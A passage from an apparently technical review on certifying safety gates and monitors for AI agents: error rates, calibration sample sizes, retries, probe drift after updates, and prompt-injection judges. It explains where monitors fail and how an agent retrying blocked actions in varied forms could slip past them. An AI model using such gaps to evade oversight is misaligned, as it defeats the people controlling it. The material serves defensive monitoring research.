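A July 2026 study by Salem and colleagues tested several such shifts on language models that could decline to answer. The target error rate among answered questions was 10%, with 95% confidence. They calibrated on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard science questions, then tested on a mix in which half the questions were hard.

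| Model | Trials over target, one threshold | Trials over target, a threshold per difficulty group |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 47% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 15% | 11% |

The difficulty groups were based on the same confidence score that the threshold used, which could have exaggerated the failure. When another model's score defined the groups, a single threshold still exceeded the target in 31% to 39% of trials.

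Even in the baseline without shift, a single threshold exceeded the target error rate in 9% to 11% of trials, about twice the intended 5%. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration set. It may also contribute that each trial estimates the error rate from a finite test set, and that the method takes the loosest threshold that passes, whereas Learn then Test stops at the first failure.

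Their own method sets a threshold for each group and falls back on broader groups where necessary. Without a shift, it had no violations in 500 trials for Qwen or Llama, but Qwen answered 48% of questions instead of 85%. A single threshold tuned to answer equally often protected the worst-served group about as well in nearly every comparison, so most of the improvement came from answering fewer questions. The group method is still useful in practice because it finds a safe answer rate automatically, whereas the single threshold had to be tuned to match that rate.

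Salem and colleagues also applied thresholds calibrated on one set of questions to another. A threshold calibrated on MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test, let Llama answer 29% of the science questions, compared with 70% after calibration on science questions. Qwen and Gemma answered none. No strategy could certify any case in transfers from NQ Open to TriviaQA, both sets of open-ended questions, even with 500 labelled examples from TriviaQA.

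Some of the zeros are not evidence about shift. Qwen and Gemma were wrong on more than 56% of MMLU-Pro questions, and no useful threshold met the target there either. Calibrating on TriviaQA alone failed even though it involves no shift, which suggests that the models' answers or confidence scores were not good enough for a 10% target.

Labelled examples from the new domain let Llama answer more of the science questions. With 25 examples it could answer none, because 25 are too few to certify a 10% error rate even if every answer is correct. It answered 28% of questions with 50 examples, 56% with 100 and 70% with 500. Adding the old MMLU-Pro data to the 500 examples reduced this to 42%, so the old data made the gate more cautious than necessary.

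A transferred threshold that fails by refusing too many questions is safer than one that lets through too many errors. When Salem and colleagues changed only the prompt, asking Qwen to reason step by step, it still answered 67% of questions under the old threshold, but the error rate rose to 20%, twice the target. Recalibrating on the new prompt reduced the error rate to 6.7%, with 36% of questions answered. The developer could not have detected the problem from the original certificate, which is calculated using only the old data.

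Kotte found that a fixed conformal threshold also exceeded its target in 14 of 16 transfers between datasets. A method that adjusts the threshold after each outcome also failed on 14 of the 16, at all seven step sizes tested. A stricter monitor certified none of the 16, although it let through 65% to 97% of outputs on data where the target was achievable. This monitor needed the true outcome of every case, including those it withheld.

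## Which error rate must an approval or a veto keep bounded?

Conformal methods can bound many error rates, but some of those rates stay low even when a gate approves every unsafe action. The developer therefore has to choose which rate to bound for approvals and which to bound for vetoes before collecting data to certify them.

### A million actions

Suppose an agent proposes a million actions, of which 1,000 are unsafe, and a gate that never escalates has a miss rate of 5% and a false-veto rate of 1%. The gate vetoes 950 unsafe actions and approves the other 50. It also vetoes 9,990 of the 999,000 safe actions, so about 91% of its 10,940 vetoes are wrong.

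| Measure | Share of what | This gate | Approving everything | Vetoing everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | All actions | 99.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Miss rate | Unsafe actions | 5% | 100% | 0% |
| False-veto rate | Safe actions | 1% | 0% | 100% |
| Unsafe share of approvals | Approved actions | 0.005% | 0.1% | No approvals |
| Wrong share of vetoes | Vetoed actions | 91% | No vetoes | 99.9% |

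Approving everything is more accurate than using the gate. The reason is a formula that Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, give for the overall error rate. With the base rate as the share of all actions that are unsafe, it becomes

error rate = base rate × miss rate + (1 − base rate) × false-veto rate.

When 0.1% of actions are unsafe, missing all of them adds only 0.1 percentage points to the overall error rate. The gate's false vetoes add 1 percentage point.

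Conformal coverage averaged over both labels has the same weakness, because always outputting the prediction set {"safe"} meets a 99% target while letting all 1,000 unsafe actions pass.

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) puts a conformal gate in front of agents that operate a phone. The gate either executes an action or holds it back, and a second model decides whether to abort a held action, ask the user or have the agent reconsider. The paper describes a budget of 1% as a limit on the harmful share of executed actions, but its formula divides the harmful executed actions by all proposed actions. Approving everything in the example gives 0.1% by that formula, well within the budget.

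They also give an example of misleading accuracy. On MobileRisk, a safety benchmark for phone agents, a general-purpose model acting as a critic was 86.9% accurate but caught only 28.6% of unsafe cases. These percentages fit a sample of 130 cases, seven of them unsafe, of which the critic caught two. In such a sample, approving every case would be 94.6% accurate.

The unsafe share of approvals seems a better target, since it is the chance that an approved action is harmful. Uddin, Khider and Bauer (2026), in *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, derive it for a gate that decides when a simple model can replace an expensive one. For a safety gate, it is

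base rate × miss rate / (base rate × miss rate + (1 − base rate) × share of safe actions approved).

The unsafe share of approvals depends heavily on how common unsafe actions are. If an attack raised the base rate from 0.1% to 10%, the example gate's share would rise from 0.005% to 0.56%, even with the same miss and false-veto rates. When unsafe actions are rare, a limit on this share can be very easy to meet. At the original 0.1% base rate, Uddin and colleagues' condition for meeting a 0.1% limit requires only that the gate's approval rate for safe actions be at least as high as its rate for unsafe ones. A 0.001% limit would require the safe rate to be about 100 times the unsafe rate, but the example gate's is only about 20 times as high.

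An approval needs a bound on the miss rate, the share of unsafe actions that are approved. This rate doesn't improve just because unsafe actions become rarer, though it can change if the kinds of unsafe actions change. The share of approved actions that are unsafe is still useful for estimating how much harm will get through.

A gate that vetoes everything has a miss rate of zero, so the developer also needs to limit how often it vetoes safe actions. Tong and colleagues minimize one error rate while keeping the other below a limit, an approach called Neyman–Pearson classification. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, apply it to language models that screen requests. They look for instructions that make the model block the fewest harmless requests while keeping the missed-attack rate within its limit.

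### From costs to thresholds

Another approach is to assign a loss to each outcome. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the optimal rule for a classifier that may decline to decide, and *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits Chow with the version based on these losses. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives its form for two labels when the loss is 1 for a mistake and c for declining. The classifier chooses a label if its probability is above 1 − c, and otherwise declines.

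A safety gate needs different prices for its two mistakes. Suppose a miss costs 1,000, a wrong veto costs 10 and a review costs 1. Assume for now that the reviewer is always right. If h is the probability that an action is unsafe, the expected costs are

- approve: 1,000h
- veto: 10(1 − h)
- escalate: 1.

Approval has a lower expected loss than review when 1,000h < 1, so h must be below 0.1%. A veto has a lower expected loss than review when 10(1 − h) < 1, so h must be above 90%. The gate should escalate everything in between. Without a reviewer, it should approve when h is below about 0.99% and veto when h is above that, because approval and a veto have equal expected losses of 9.9 at that point. Review can therefore reduce the expected loss only if its own loss is below 9.9.

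The five probes gave the branch deletion a mean score of 0.034. If that is the true probability of harm, h, the expected loss is 34 for approval, 9.66 for a veto and 1 for a review, so the gate should escalate the deletion for review. The small spread among the probes doesn't change this, because all three losses are linear in h and depend only on its average. The spread could matter only as a reason to doubt the average.

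In the million-action example, Chow's rule would also send the flagged actions to a reviewer instead of vetoing them, because their average chance of being unsafe is 8.7%, far below the 90% needed for a veto. Vetoing them all gives a total loss of 149,900, including the loss from the 50 misses. Sending them to an error-free reviewer reduces the total to 60,940.

Real reviewers make mistakes. If a reviewer approves 86.4% of unsafe actions, as testers did in Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts, and never refuses a safe one, the expected cost of escalation rises to 1 + 864h. Escalation then has the lowest expected cost only when h is between about 0.7% and 1.0%, instead of between 0.1% and 90%. For the branch deletion, escalation would have an expected cost of about 30, which is higher than that of a veto.

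Chow's rule also requires the correct value of h. According to *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018), the rule is optimal only when the probabilities are known exactly, which is impossible in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that errors in the probabilities make the rule suboptimal, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. The approval threshold in the example requires especially accurate probabilities. If a probe outputs 0.0005 for actions that are unsafe one time in 200, the gate approves them at an expected cost of 5 each, although a review costs only 1.

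However, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out, the gate only has to determine which side of each threshold an action's probability lies on, not its exact value. The developer can therefore use the costs to decide where to look for thresholds, and labelled cases to measure the error rates those thresholds produce.

### How many unsafe cases a certificate takes

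Suppose a developer fixes a gate, tests it on n independent unsafe cases, and finds that it approves none of them. If the gate's true miss rate were r, the chance of this result would be (1 − r)ⁿ. To rule out miss rates of r or more with 95% confidence, that chance must be at most 5%:

(1 − r)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − r).

An exact calculation also gives the number needed if the gate misses one case.

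| Miss rate to certify | Unsafe cases needed with no misses | Unsafe cases needed with one miss | Random actions needed to find the first number, at a base rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | About 59,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | About 299,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | About 3 million |

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a quick estimate for surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. If it has occurred in none of n operations, and n is above 30, the upper 95% limit on its rate is about 3/n.

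These are minimum numbers, and a good gate can still fail the test. A gate with a true miss rate of 0.5% has a 22% chance of catching all 299 cases needed to certify a miss rate of 1%. A gate with a true miss rate of 0.1% has a 74% chance.

Rare classes often have too few examples. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) describes a dataset with only 31 cases of the cancer mesothelioma, about half of the 59 needed. Even catching all 31 would show, with 95% confidence, only that a classifier's miss rate was below about 9.2%.

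Developers who can't find enough unsafe actions in real traffic can write or generate them. This makes it easier to reach 2,995 cases, but the certificate then covers only unsafe actions like the ones they wrote or generated.

Adding probes to an ensemble does not add unsafe cases. Five probes tested on 59 unsafe actions produce 295 verdicts but provide only 59 independent tests of the gate. Counting all 295 as independent would appear to certify a miss rate of about 1% when the data support only 5%. Five penalized logistic regressions, for example, would give the same 59 verdicts five times. The gate combines the probes' scores into one decision per action, and the certificate applies to that decision even if the probes make different mistakes. A better ensemble can improve the gate's chance of passing, but it doesn't reduce the number of cases required.

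The same applies to cases that are near-copies. A hundred paraphrases of one attack provide much less evidence than a hundred separate attacks, because a gate that misses one paraphrase may miss the others for the same reason.

The formula also assumes that the developer fixed the threshold before seeing the test results. A common shortcut is to adjust the threshold until the observed error rate is 5%. Tong and colleagues simulated this 1,000 times, with about 500 cases of the relevant class on average, and only about half of the resulting thresholds kept the true error rate below 5%.

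Choosing among many gates creates a similar problem, because a bad gate can pass by luck. Jawad and colleagues correct for this by dividing the allowed 5% chance of error by the number of candidates. If a developer tested probes from 100 seeds on the same unsafe cases and kept one that passed, certifying a 1% miss rate would take 757 cases without a miss, instead of 299. Choosing the seed on separate validation data removes the need for the extra cases, because the developer then tests only one gate.

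### Steps, tasks and repeated attempts

An agent may take dozens of steps to finish a task, so the developer also has to decide whether an error rate applies to each step or to the whole task. If a gate wrongly flags 5% of safe steps, and its errors are independent, the chance that it interrupts a safe ten-step task is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40.1%.

Gao also gives the limits when the errors are not independent. The chance of a false alarm in a task stays at 5% if the gate flags either all ten steps or none, and reaches 50% if it never flags more than one. The developer can't determine where in this range the task rate lies from the per-step rate alone. To guarantee a task rate of at most 5% however the errors are related, the gate would have to keep the per-step rate at 0.5%.

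Users might therefore find the example gate more disruptive than its 1% false-veto rate suggests. If errors are independent, it would interrupt 9.6% of safe ten-step tasks and 63% of safe hundred-step tasks.

Misses build up in a similar way when an agent retries a blocked action in slightly different forms. If the gate has a 5% chance of missing each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is about 40%. If all ten attempts receive the same score, that chance stays at 5%. An agent that learns from each refusal could get through more often than either figure, because its later attempts may be more likely to pass.

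A limit on attempts helps, such as the one in Claude Code's gate, which asks the user after three consecutive blocks. At a miss rate of 5% per attempt, an unsafe action would have a 14% chance of getting through within three independent tries.

A developer can certify repeated attempts directly by treating each task as one case, which the gate passes only if it blocks every unsafe attempt. Certifying a miss rate of at most 5% per task then requires 59 independent unsafe tasks, all fully blocked. Deriving the same limit from single attempts, with ten allowed per task, would require certifying a miss rate of at most 0.5% per attempt, which takes 598 cases without a miss. The direct test works only if the agent retries in the test as it does in use.

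Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, define both errors for a whole sequence of outputs. A false alarm is an alarm at any point in a safe sequence, and a missed detection is an unsafe sequence with no alarm. With one threshold, their monitor can control either error but not both. A low miss rate came with a high false-alarm rate. They knew of no earlier monitoring tool for language models that guaranteed a miss rate.

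A gate with two thresholds can limit both how often it approves unsafe cases and how often it vetoes safe ones, because the developer can set the approval threshold using unsafe cases and the veto threshold using safe ones. If the thresholds cross because the scores separate safe from unsafe cases well, either threshold can serve as a single cut-off that meets both limits. The more the scores of safe and unsafe cases overlap, the more cases the gate has to escalate.

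Schirmer and colleagues' definition of a miss suits a monitor that ends the sequence at its first alarm, provided the alarm comes before the damage. An alarm on the last step of a task is too late if the agent deleted a database on the second step. A gate that blocks individual actions and lets the agent continue has to stop every unsafe action, so a single unsafe approval should count as a miss for the whole task.

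The gate's threshold also depends on the number of attempts per task. Gao grouped attempts at the same task and set a separate threshold for each group size to keep the false-alarm rate per group at or below 5%. A text-based monitor flagged an unsafe attempt in 5 of 14 unsafe tasks with one attempt each, but in only 2 of 38 with ten attempts each. The samples are small and contain different tasks, but a lower detection rate makes sense because ten attempts give a safe task more chances to set off a false alarm, which requires a stricter threshold.

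### A separate limit for each type of harm

A gate can meet an overall error limit and still miss every case of a rare type of harm, as with the attacks hidden in long documents. Setting a separate limit for each type prevents this but requires many more examples of unsafe cases.

Suppose there are ten equally common types of harm, and the gate catches all 299 unsafe test cases. The developer can then be 95% confident that the overall miss rate is at most 1%. But each type has only about 30 cases, which support a limit of about 9.5%. To certify 1% for each type separately, the developer needs 299 cases of each, with no misses. To be 95% confident that all ten limits hold at once, the developer can divide the 5% chance of error equally among them, which raises the requirement to 528 cases of each type, or 5,280 in total.

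The limit on the miss rate can differ between actions. A developer might require a miss rate of at most 0.1% for deleting production data, which takes 2,995 labelled cases, and accept 5% for deleting scratch files, which takes 59. Most of the labelling effort then goes to the actions where a miss does the most damage.

False vetoes can also be concentrated in one group. Gao notes that limiting the average false-alarm rate does not limit the rate for the worst-affected group. In one test, a text-based monitor raised two false alarms in 75 safe tasks, and both were among the 14 tasks that used the messaging service Slack. Two alarms are too few to establish a pattern, and a limit for Slack users could not be certified from 14 tasks.

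### Retesting after a model update

Updating a language model can change the activations a probe reads. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then tested the unchanged probes on updated versions of those models. The tests covered 2,520 combinations of model, probe type, update, layer and training sample.

Quantization, which stores a model's weights with less numerical precision, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning with small adapters did so in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method.

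Across all updates, the share of such drops varied about sevenfold between types of probe:

| What the probe detects | Share of cases where AUROC fell by at least 0.05 |
|---|---|
| Personal information | 57% |
| Harmful requests | 36% |
| High-stakes situations | 21% |
| Unsafe prompts, as opposed to safe ones that resemble them | 8% |

AUROC understates the effect on a gate with a strict limit on false alarms. For the probes that detect harmful requests, the median drop was only 0.024 in AUROC, but 10 percentage points in the share of harmful requests caught at a 1% false-alarm rate.

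In most of the cases Duan checked, retrained probes recovered almost all the lost performance, so the updated models had usually kept the information but changed how they represented it. All members of a seed ensemble learned to read the old representation, so this change can affect them all, and their agreement after an update doesn't show that they still work.

Duan also found that a probe can be repaired without new labels by running the same prompts through the old and new models and fitting a map from the new activations back to the old ones. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair, but a repair counted as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or raised AUROC above 0.70. Meeting that standard is far from enough to restore a certified miss rate, so the developer still has to test the whole gate on unsafe cases after repairing the probe.

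A developer can test the gate on the same unsafe cases again if nobody has used the earlier results to adjust it. Once the developer has fixed the gate's mistakes on those cases, passing the test again is much weaker evidence that the gate works on new ones. Jawad and colleagues allow some reuse by limiting what each test reveals about the held-out cases, and they stop their search when the allowed reuse runs out.

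Frequent retesting also gives a bad gate more chances to pass. A single test needs 299 unsafe cases without a miss to certify a miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence. For 95% confidence that none of 12 monthly certificates is wrong, each test needs 546.

### What each decision requires

For an approval, the developer needs a certified limit on the miss rate for each serious type of harm, measured over all the attempts an agent can make. The limit must also keep the number of incidents acceptable. If 1,000 of a million actions are unsafe, a 1% limit allows ten misses and a 0.1% limit allows one. Ten misses may be tolerable if someone can restore a deleted branch from a backup, but unacceptable if nobody can.

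A veto needs a certified limit on the share of safe tasks that the gate interrupts. That limit is usually easier to certify because safe tasks are common, although the developer still needs enough of them in each group of users. When 91% of vetoes are wrong, as in the example, the user also needs a way to challenge one. A veto that only makes the agent find another route is much less disruptive than one that ends the task.

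Escalation requires reviewers who catch the unsafe actions the gate sends them. Suppose the example gate escalates its 10,940 flagged actions instead of vetoing them, and the reviewers refuse only 13.6% of the unsafe ones, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment. They would approve about 821 of the 950 unsafe actions. Adding the 50 that the gate missed, the whole system would have a miss rate of 87%, although the gate's own miss rate is 5%. The developer should therefore test the gate and its reviewers together.

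Each escalation also burdens someone. If the developer employs reviewers, it pays for their time and the user has to wait. At one minute each, the 10,940 reviews would take about 182 hours. If escalations go to the user instead, the user does the reviewing and may be harmed by a wrong approval. If nobody is available to review, blocking the action prevents the user from proceeding with it, while letting it through approves it without a certificate.

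Feng and colleagues report an over-intervention rate of 0.42% on harmless tasks, but 19% on a set of tasks built around harmful actions. People who do legitimate work close to something dangerous, such as security testing, could therefore be interrupted much more often than average.

The cost is highest when the developer has too few unsafe cases to certify any approval threshold, so the gate has to escalate every action. At the prices in the example, reviewing a million actions costs 1,000,000, as much as the 1,000 misses it could prevent. Whoever pays for the reviews then has little reason to keep the gate on, especially if someone else would pay for the misses.

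## How have probe gates with statistical guarantees performed?

Several groups have tested gates with calibrated thresholds on held-out cases. The guarantees usually held when the cases came from the same source as the calibration data, but held less often on new tasks. Many of the guarantees covered only false alarms, so a gate could stay within its limit and still miss most of the unsafe cases.

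### Four monitors with locked thresholds

Gao used the same procedure on four tasks to set the threshold above which a monitor's score raises an alarm. Gao chose each threshold on calibration data so that, with 95% confidence, at most 5% or 10% of safe cases would raise false alarms, and then applied it unchanged to the test data. If a gate vetoes whatever raises an alarm, its false-veto rate is the monitor's false-alarm rate.

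| Task | What the monitor predicts | Safe calibration cases |
|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | Whether a conversation is high-stakes | 69 |
| LASR | Whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request, before it writes anything | 372 |
| AgentDojo | Whether an agent will follow an instruction that an attacker planted in a tool's output | 100 |
| ST-WebAgentBench | Whether a browser agent will fail its task | 23 |

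The event that the monitor predicts counts as the unsafe outcome, even when that event is a refusal, which is not itself dangerous. In each task, Gao compared a text-based monitor, an activation probe and a combination of the two.

Calibration and test cases came from the same benchmark. For AgentDojo and ST-WebAgentBench, Gao fixed the protocol before generating the test data. The other two analyses are retrospective, because Gao had already seen earlier results on those benchmarks.

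Gao found an example of each of the three ways a threshold can fail: there may be too few calibration cases to set it, too few unsafe cases may score above it, or it may stop working on new data.

### High AUROC with few detections

AUROC is the chance that a random unsafe case outscores a random safe one. It gives every safe case equal weight, but the threshold for a 5% false-alarm limit depends only on the highest-scoring safe cases. Suppose 6% of safe cases score above every unsafe case and the other 94% score below them all. The AUROC is then 0.94, which is high. But keeping false alarms to 5% requires a threshold among the top 6% of safe scores, all of which are above every unsafe case, so the monitor catches no unsafe cases.

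Gao's results show how large this gap can be in practice:

| Task and monitor | AUROC | Unsafe cases caught, 5% budget | Unsafe cases caught, 10% budget | Actual false alarms, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure, probe and text | 0.957 | 64% | 74% | 2.3% |
| LASR, probe and text | 0.935 | 72% | 78% | 9.1% |
| AgentDojo, probe on the last token | 0.803 | 5% | 53% | 18.7% |
| AgentDojo, probe on averaged activations | 0.922 | 0% | 11% | 0% |
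| ST-WebAgentBench, probe on the last token | 0.874 | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

The AgentDojo probe with an AUROC of 0.922 caught none of 38 unsafe cases at the 5% budget. It raised no false alarms either, so no attempt in the test scored above its threshold. The AUROC and the detection rate measure slightly different things, since the AUROC compares single attempts while the detection rate groups ten attempts at the same case. This probe was a secondary analysis. The probe Gao chose in advance as the main one, which reads the last token, caught two of the 38.

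On Models Under Pressure, part of the shortfall comes from the small calibration set. With 69 safe cases, the only threshold that meets the 5% budget with enough confidence is the highest score among them. On average, one in 70 new safe cases (1.4%) would exceed that threshold, so the monitor flags far fewer safe cases than the budget allows and loses detections. More calibration cases would allow a lower threshold.

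They would not have helped much on LASR, where the activation probe caught 72% at the 5% budget and a threshold with no allowance for sampling error would have caught only 75%. This is mainly because some refused requests score no higher than ordinary ones.

A developer who chooses between probes by AUROC can pick the one that detects less at the chosen false-alarm budget. Gao retrained the LASR probe to rank well only where the false-alarm rate is below 10%. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10% budget rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. Gao had already seen the test results by then, and a similar attempt for the 5% budget cut detection from 72% to 57%, so this example illustrates the problem but is not a reason to recommend the training method.

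Schirmer and colleagues found that detection varied just as much for monitors that read text. Their thresholds kept false alarms within the limit on two sets of harmful conversations, but the monitor caught nearly all the harmful outputs in one set, FineHarm, and fewer than 80% in the other, a collection of attacks by human testers. The classifier used on FineHarm had been trained on other examples from the same dataset, while the one used on the attacks was a general-purpose safety classifier.

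Schirmer and colleagues monitored solutions to mathematics problems with a false-alarm limit of about 30%. A dedicated checking model caught over 90% of the wrong solutions, while using the solver's own token probabilities, which takes less compute, caught about half.

These thresholds limit only wrong vetoes, so they can't justify an approval. On Models Under Pressure, the combined monitor kept wrong vetoes well below its 5% limit but missed 36% of high-stakes conversations.

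### Too little data to set a threshold

The ST-WebAgentBench monitor had only 23 independent safe calibration cases. Even if Gao had used the highest of the 23 scores as the threshold, the 95% upper limit on the false-alarm rate would have been 12.2%, above both budgets. Gao therefore set no threshold, so the monitor raised no alarms, and its false-alarm rate of zero is not evidence of how well it works.

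The shortage was easy to overlook because the benchmark's test runs alone contained 2,237 scored browser steps. But many steps belong to the same run, and many runs share a task template, so Gao counted each template once.

### Thresholds on unfamiliar tasks

AgentDojo had enough calibration cases, but the threshold set on them allowed too many false alarms in the test. To keep the false-alarm rate within 10%, Gao set the threshold at the fifth-highest of 100 safe scores, which gave an upper limit of 8.9% on that rate. In the test, the main probe raised false alarms on 14 of 75 safe cases, or 18.7%.

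Chance is unlikely to explain the 14 false alarms. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the expected number would have been about four, and the probability of 14 or more would have been 0.17%. Both sets used the same agent, attack and benchmark, but the user tasks were different, which may have been enough to change the scores. The text-based monitor had 15 false alarms, so the problem was not specific to activations.

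Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested transfer more directly in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, using models that turn camera images and instructions into a robot's movements. Their probe, a small recurrent network, reads the model's activations step by step and scores the risk that the robot is about to fail. They labelled when each failure began, then used Learn-then-Test to simultaneously limit the share of successful runs with an alarm and the share of failures without an alarm in time.

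On familiar tasks, both limits held in every certified run of the new method, compared with 57% to 71% of runs for earlier methods. On tasks absent from the calibration data, the false-alarm limit held in only 40% to 86% of the new method's certified runs, which was still better than the 0% to 21% for earlier methods.

### What the activations added

Gao also found that adding the probe to the text-based monitor raised detection at the 5% budget. On Models Under Pressure, detection rose from 38% to 64%, with a 95% interval of 15 to 43 percentage points for the gain. On LASR, it rose from 61% to 72%. The gains were smaller at the 10% budget, and the one on Models Under Pressure could have been due to chance.

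Of the 969 LASR test requests, 207 also appeared in the training data. Without them, the combined monitor still caught 71% of refusals at the 5% budget, eight percentage points more than the text-based monitor.

On AgentDojo, adding the probe did not improve detection. At the 10% budget, the combined monitor caught the same 22 of 38 unsafe cases as the text-based monitor.

In principle, a text-based monitor could always match a probe. The language model computes its activations from the text, so they contain no information about the outcome that the text lacks. A probe helps when it makes that information easier to extract with limited data or computation. Whether it does depends on the task and the quality of the text-based monitor.

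Gao required a valid alarm policy to catch at least 80% of unsafe cases at both budgets, and none of the four monitors met that requirement. The 80% threshold was a rule for the project, not a general standard. The AgentDojo test covers one type of attack, one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model, and two fewer unsafe cases than Gao planned. The four tasks aren't a random sample, so the results don't show how often such monitors fail. Gao also didn't measure the burden of false alarms on the people who handle them.

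### Predicting when a review will help

A gate that escalates also has to choose which cases to send. The usual rule sends the cases the probe is least sure about, but a reviewer may be wrong about those cases too, and the probe may be sure of a wrong verdict. In Calibrate-Then-Delegate, Pona and colleagues train a second probe to predict whether a review would improve the verdict. For a case with a known label, the value of a review is

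v = (reviewer's probability for the correct label) − (probe's probability for the correct label).

The second probe learns to predict v from the same activations. The gate escalates a case when the predicted value exceeds a threshold, so it doesn't need to compare the case with others. Learn-then-Test can set the threshold to minimize errors while limiting the share of cases sent to the reviewer, or to minimize reviews while limiting the error rate.

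The conversation about damaging a car's tires, which the first probe confidently misjudged, shows the difference. The reviewer put the probability of high stakes near 1, so v was about 1. The uncertainty rule ranked it 100th in a batch of 128, too low for a 20% budget, which covers about the top 25. The second probe escalated it.

In another example, the first probe correctly gave a medical scan report a score of 0.051, but the reviewer was almost certain, wrongly, that it was high-stakes. The uncertainty rule ranked this case 24th and sent it to the reviewer. The second probe kept the first probe's verdict.

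Pona and colleagues tested the method on four sets of conversations and documents. With Gemma-3-27B as the reviewer and a budget of 35%, it beat the uncertainty rule by 4.0 points of AUROC and 2.8 points of accuracy. Nearly all the gain came from the second probe's ranking, which alone gave a 3.8-point AUROC advantage when both methods had to use their whole budget.

With a reviewer less accurate than the probe, the gains at the same budget were 4.4 and 6.6 points. The gate also stopped escalating cases when review wouldn't help, so it escalated only about 35% of cases on a budget of 80%.

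Some of the second probe's gain may come from its training data. It trained on 1,380 labelled examples from the same four sources as the test cases, whereas the first probe trained only on synthetic conversations. The second probe's predictions for the stronger reviewer also had a rank correlation of only 0.33 with the true values.

### The price of a tested threshold

Pona and colleagues checked the guarantees by repeatedly splitting the same test data at random into calibration and evaluation cases. With a review budget of 30% and a permitted failure rate of 10%, the gate went over budget in 3.0% to 8.6% of 500 trials, depending on the reviewer and the version of the method.

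The test of the error limit is more informative because it compares a gate that has a statistical guarantee with one that doesn't. Both aimed for an error rate of at most 20%. The first accepted a threshold only if it passed a statistical test at 90% confidence, while the second accepted any threshold whose observed error was low enough.

| | With a statistical test | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with an error rate over 20% | 5.6% | 43.6% |
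| Trials that returned a threshold | 66.0% | 99.2% |
| Average share of cases reviewed | 45.2% | 20.8% |
| Average accuracy | 82.3% | 80.3% |

The tested gate needed more than twice as many reviews as the untested one, and in a third of trials it found no acceptable threshold. It exceeded the limit in about 8.5% of the trials in which it found one. The untested gate met the target on average but missed it in almost half of the trials.

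Even the tested limit is too weak for approving dangerous actions. It applies to missed high-stakes cases and false alarms combined, and the datasets contained equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes cases. A gate with a 20% overall error rate and no false alarms would therefore miss 40% of high-stakes cases.

### Probes that predict a model's own behaviour

Labels are much easier to obtain when the probe predicts what the language model is about to do, because the developer can let the model finish and check. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, trained linear probes on the activations of the last input token, mostly with Llama-3.1-8B. Before the model wrote anything, each probe predicted the model's eventual behavior, such as which answer it would choose after reasoning aloud or whether it would refuse. If the probe was confident enough, the system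 used its prediction and skipped the rest of the computation. Otherwise, the model continued.

Ashok and May present this as conformal prediction with a guarantee, but their rule chooses the lowest confidence threshold at which the probe was at least 90% accurate on the validation cases it answered. Like the untested gate in the previous comparison, this rule doesn't allow for sampling error. An ordinary conformal guarantee wouldn't guarantee accuracy on the answered cases either, because it averages over all cases, not just those the probe answers.

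In practice, the probes were still over 90% accurate on the cases they decided when predicting whether the model would refuse or decline to answer. They decided 83% of cases in a set of jailbreaks and harmless prompts, but only 44% and 15% in two sets of questions, some of them unanswerable. Their accuracy fell to 84% on one dataset, below the 90% target, when they predicted whether the model would break a required output format.

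Across 27 classification datasets, the probes cut computation by 65% on average, and accuracy fell by at most 1.3 points. The probes' mistakes did limited harm partly because the full model also tended to get those questions wrong. This overlap is useful for saving computation, but it would be a weakness in a safety check, which has to catch the model's mistakes.

In those tests, the calibration and test data came from the same dataset. For two of the five types of task, Ashok and May also tested each probe on a dataset that wasn't used to train or calibrate it. Accuracy fell by 2.3 points on average, while savings rose to 81%. The 81% is an average over fewer datasets than the earlier savings figure, so the two aren't directly comparable, but the probes evidently didn't abstain more often on unfamiliar data.

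The probes' accuracy was close to chance at predicting whether the model's answer to a multiple-choice question would be wrong, so calibration could not have made them a useful gate for that purpose.

### Certified instructions for a judge

Jawad and colleagues did limit the miss rate, but for a prompted language model instead of a probe. The model reads a request or response and outputs only a decision to block or allow it. Since there is no score, and so no threshold to calibrate, they certify the model's instructions instead. They guarantee with 90% confidence that the miss rate on new cases from the same distribution is at or below a chosen target.

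One of their methods writes 20 sets of instructions and tests each on separate labelled cases. The other keeps rewriting its instructions using examples of its mistakes, with only limited feedback from the certification data. With GPT-5.4 mini as the judge, the rewriting method gave these results on two sets of prompt injections, which are attacks that hide instructions in a model's input:

| Target miss rate | BIPIA: attacks missed | BIPIA: harmless inputs allowed | Deepset: attacks missed | Deepset: harmless inputs allowed |
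|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 78% | 4% | 94% |
| 20% | 14% | 85% | 5% | 99% |
| 30% | 18% | 89% | 9% | 100% |

Every certified judge in the study stayed within its target on the test data. The method with a fixed list of 20 couldn't certify any judge in four of the 12 prompt-injection settings, while the rewriting method certified at least one in every setting.

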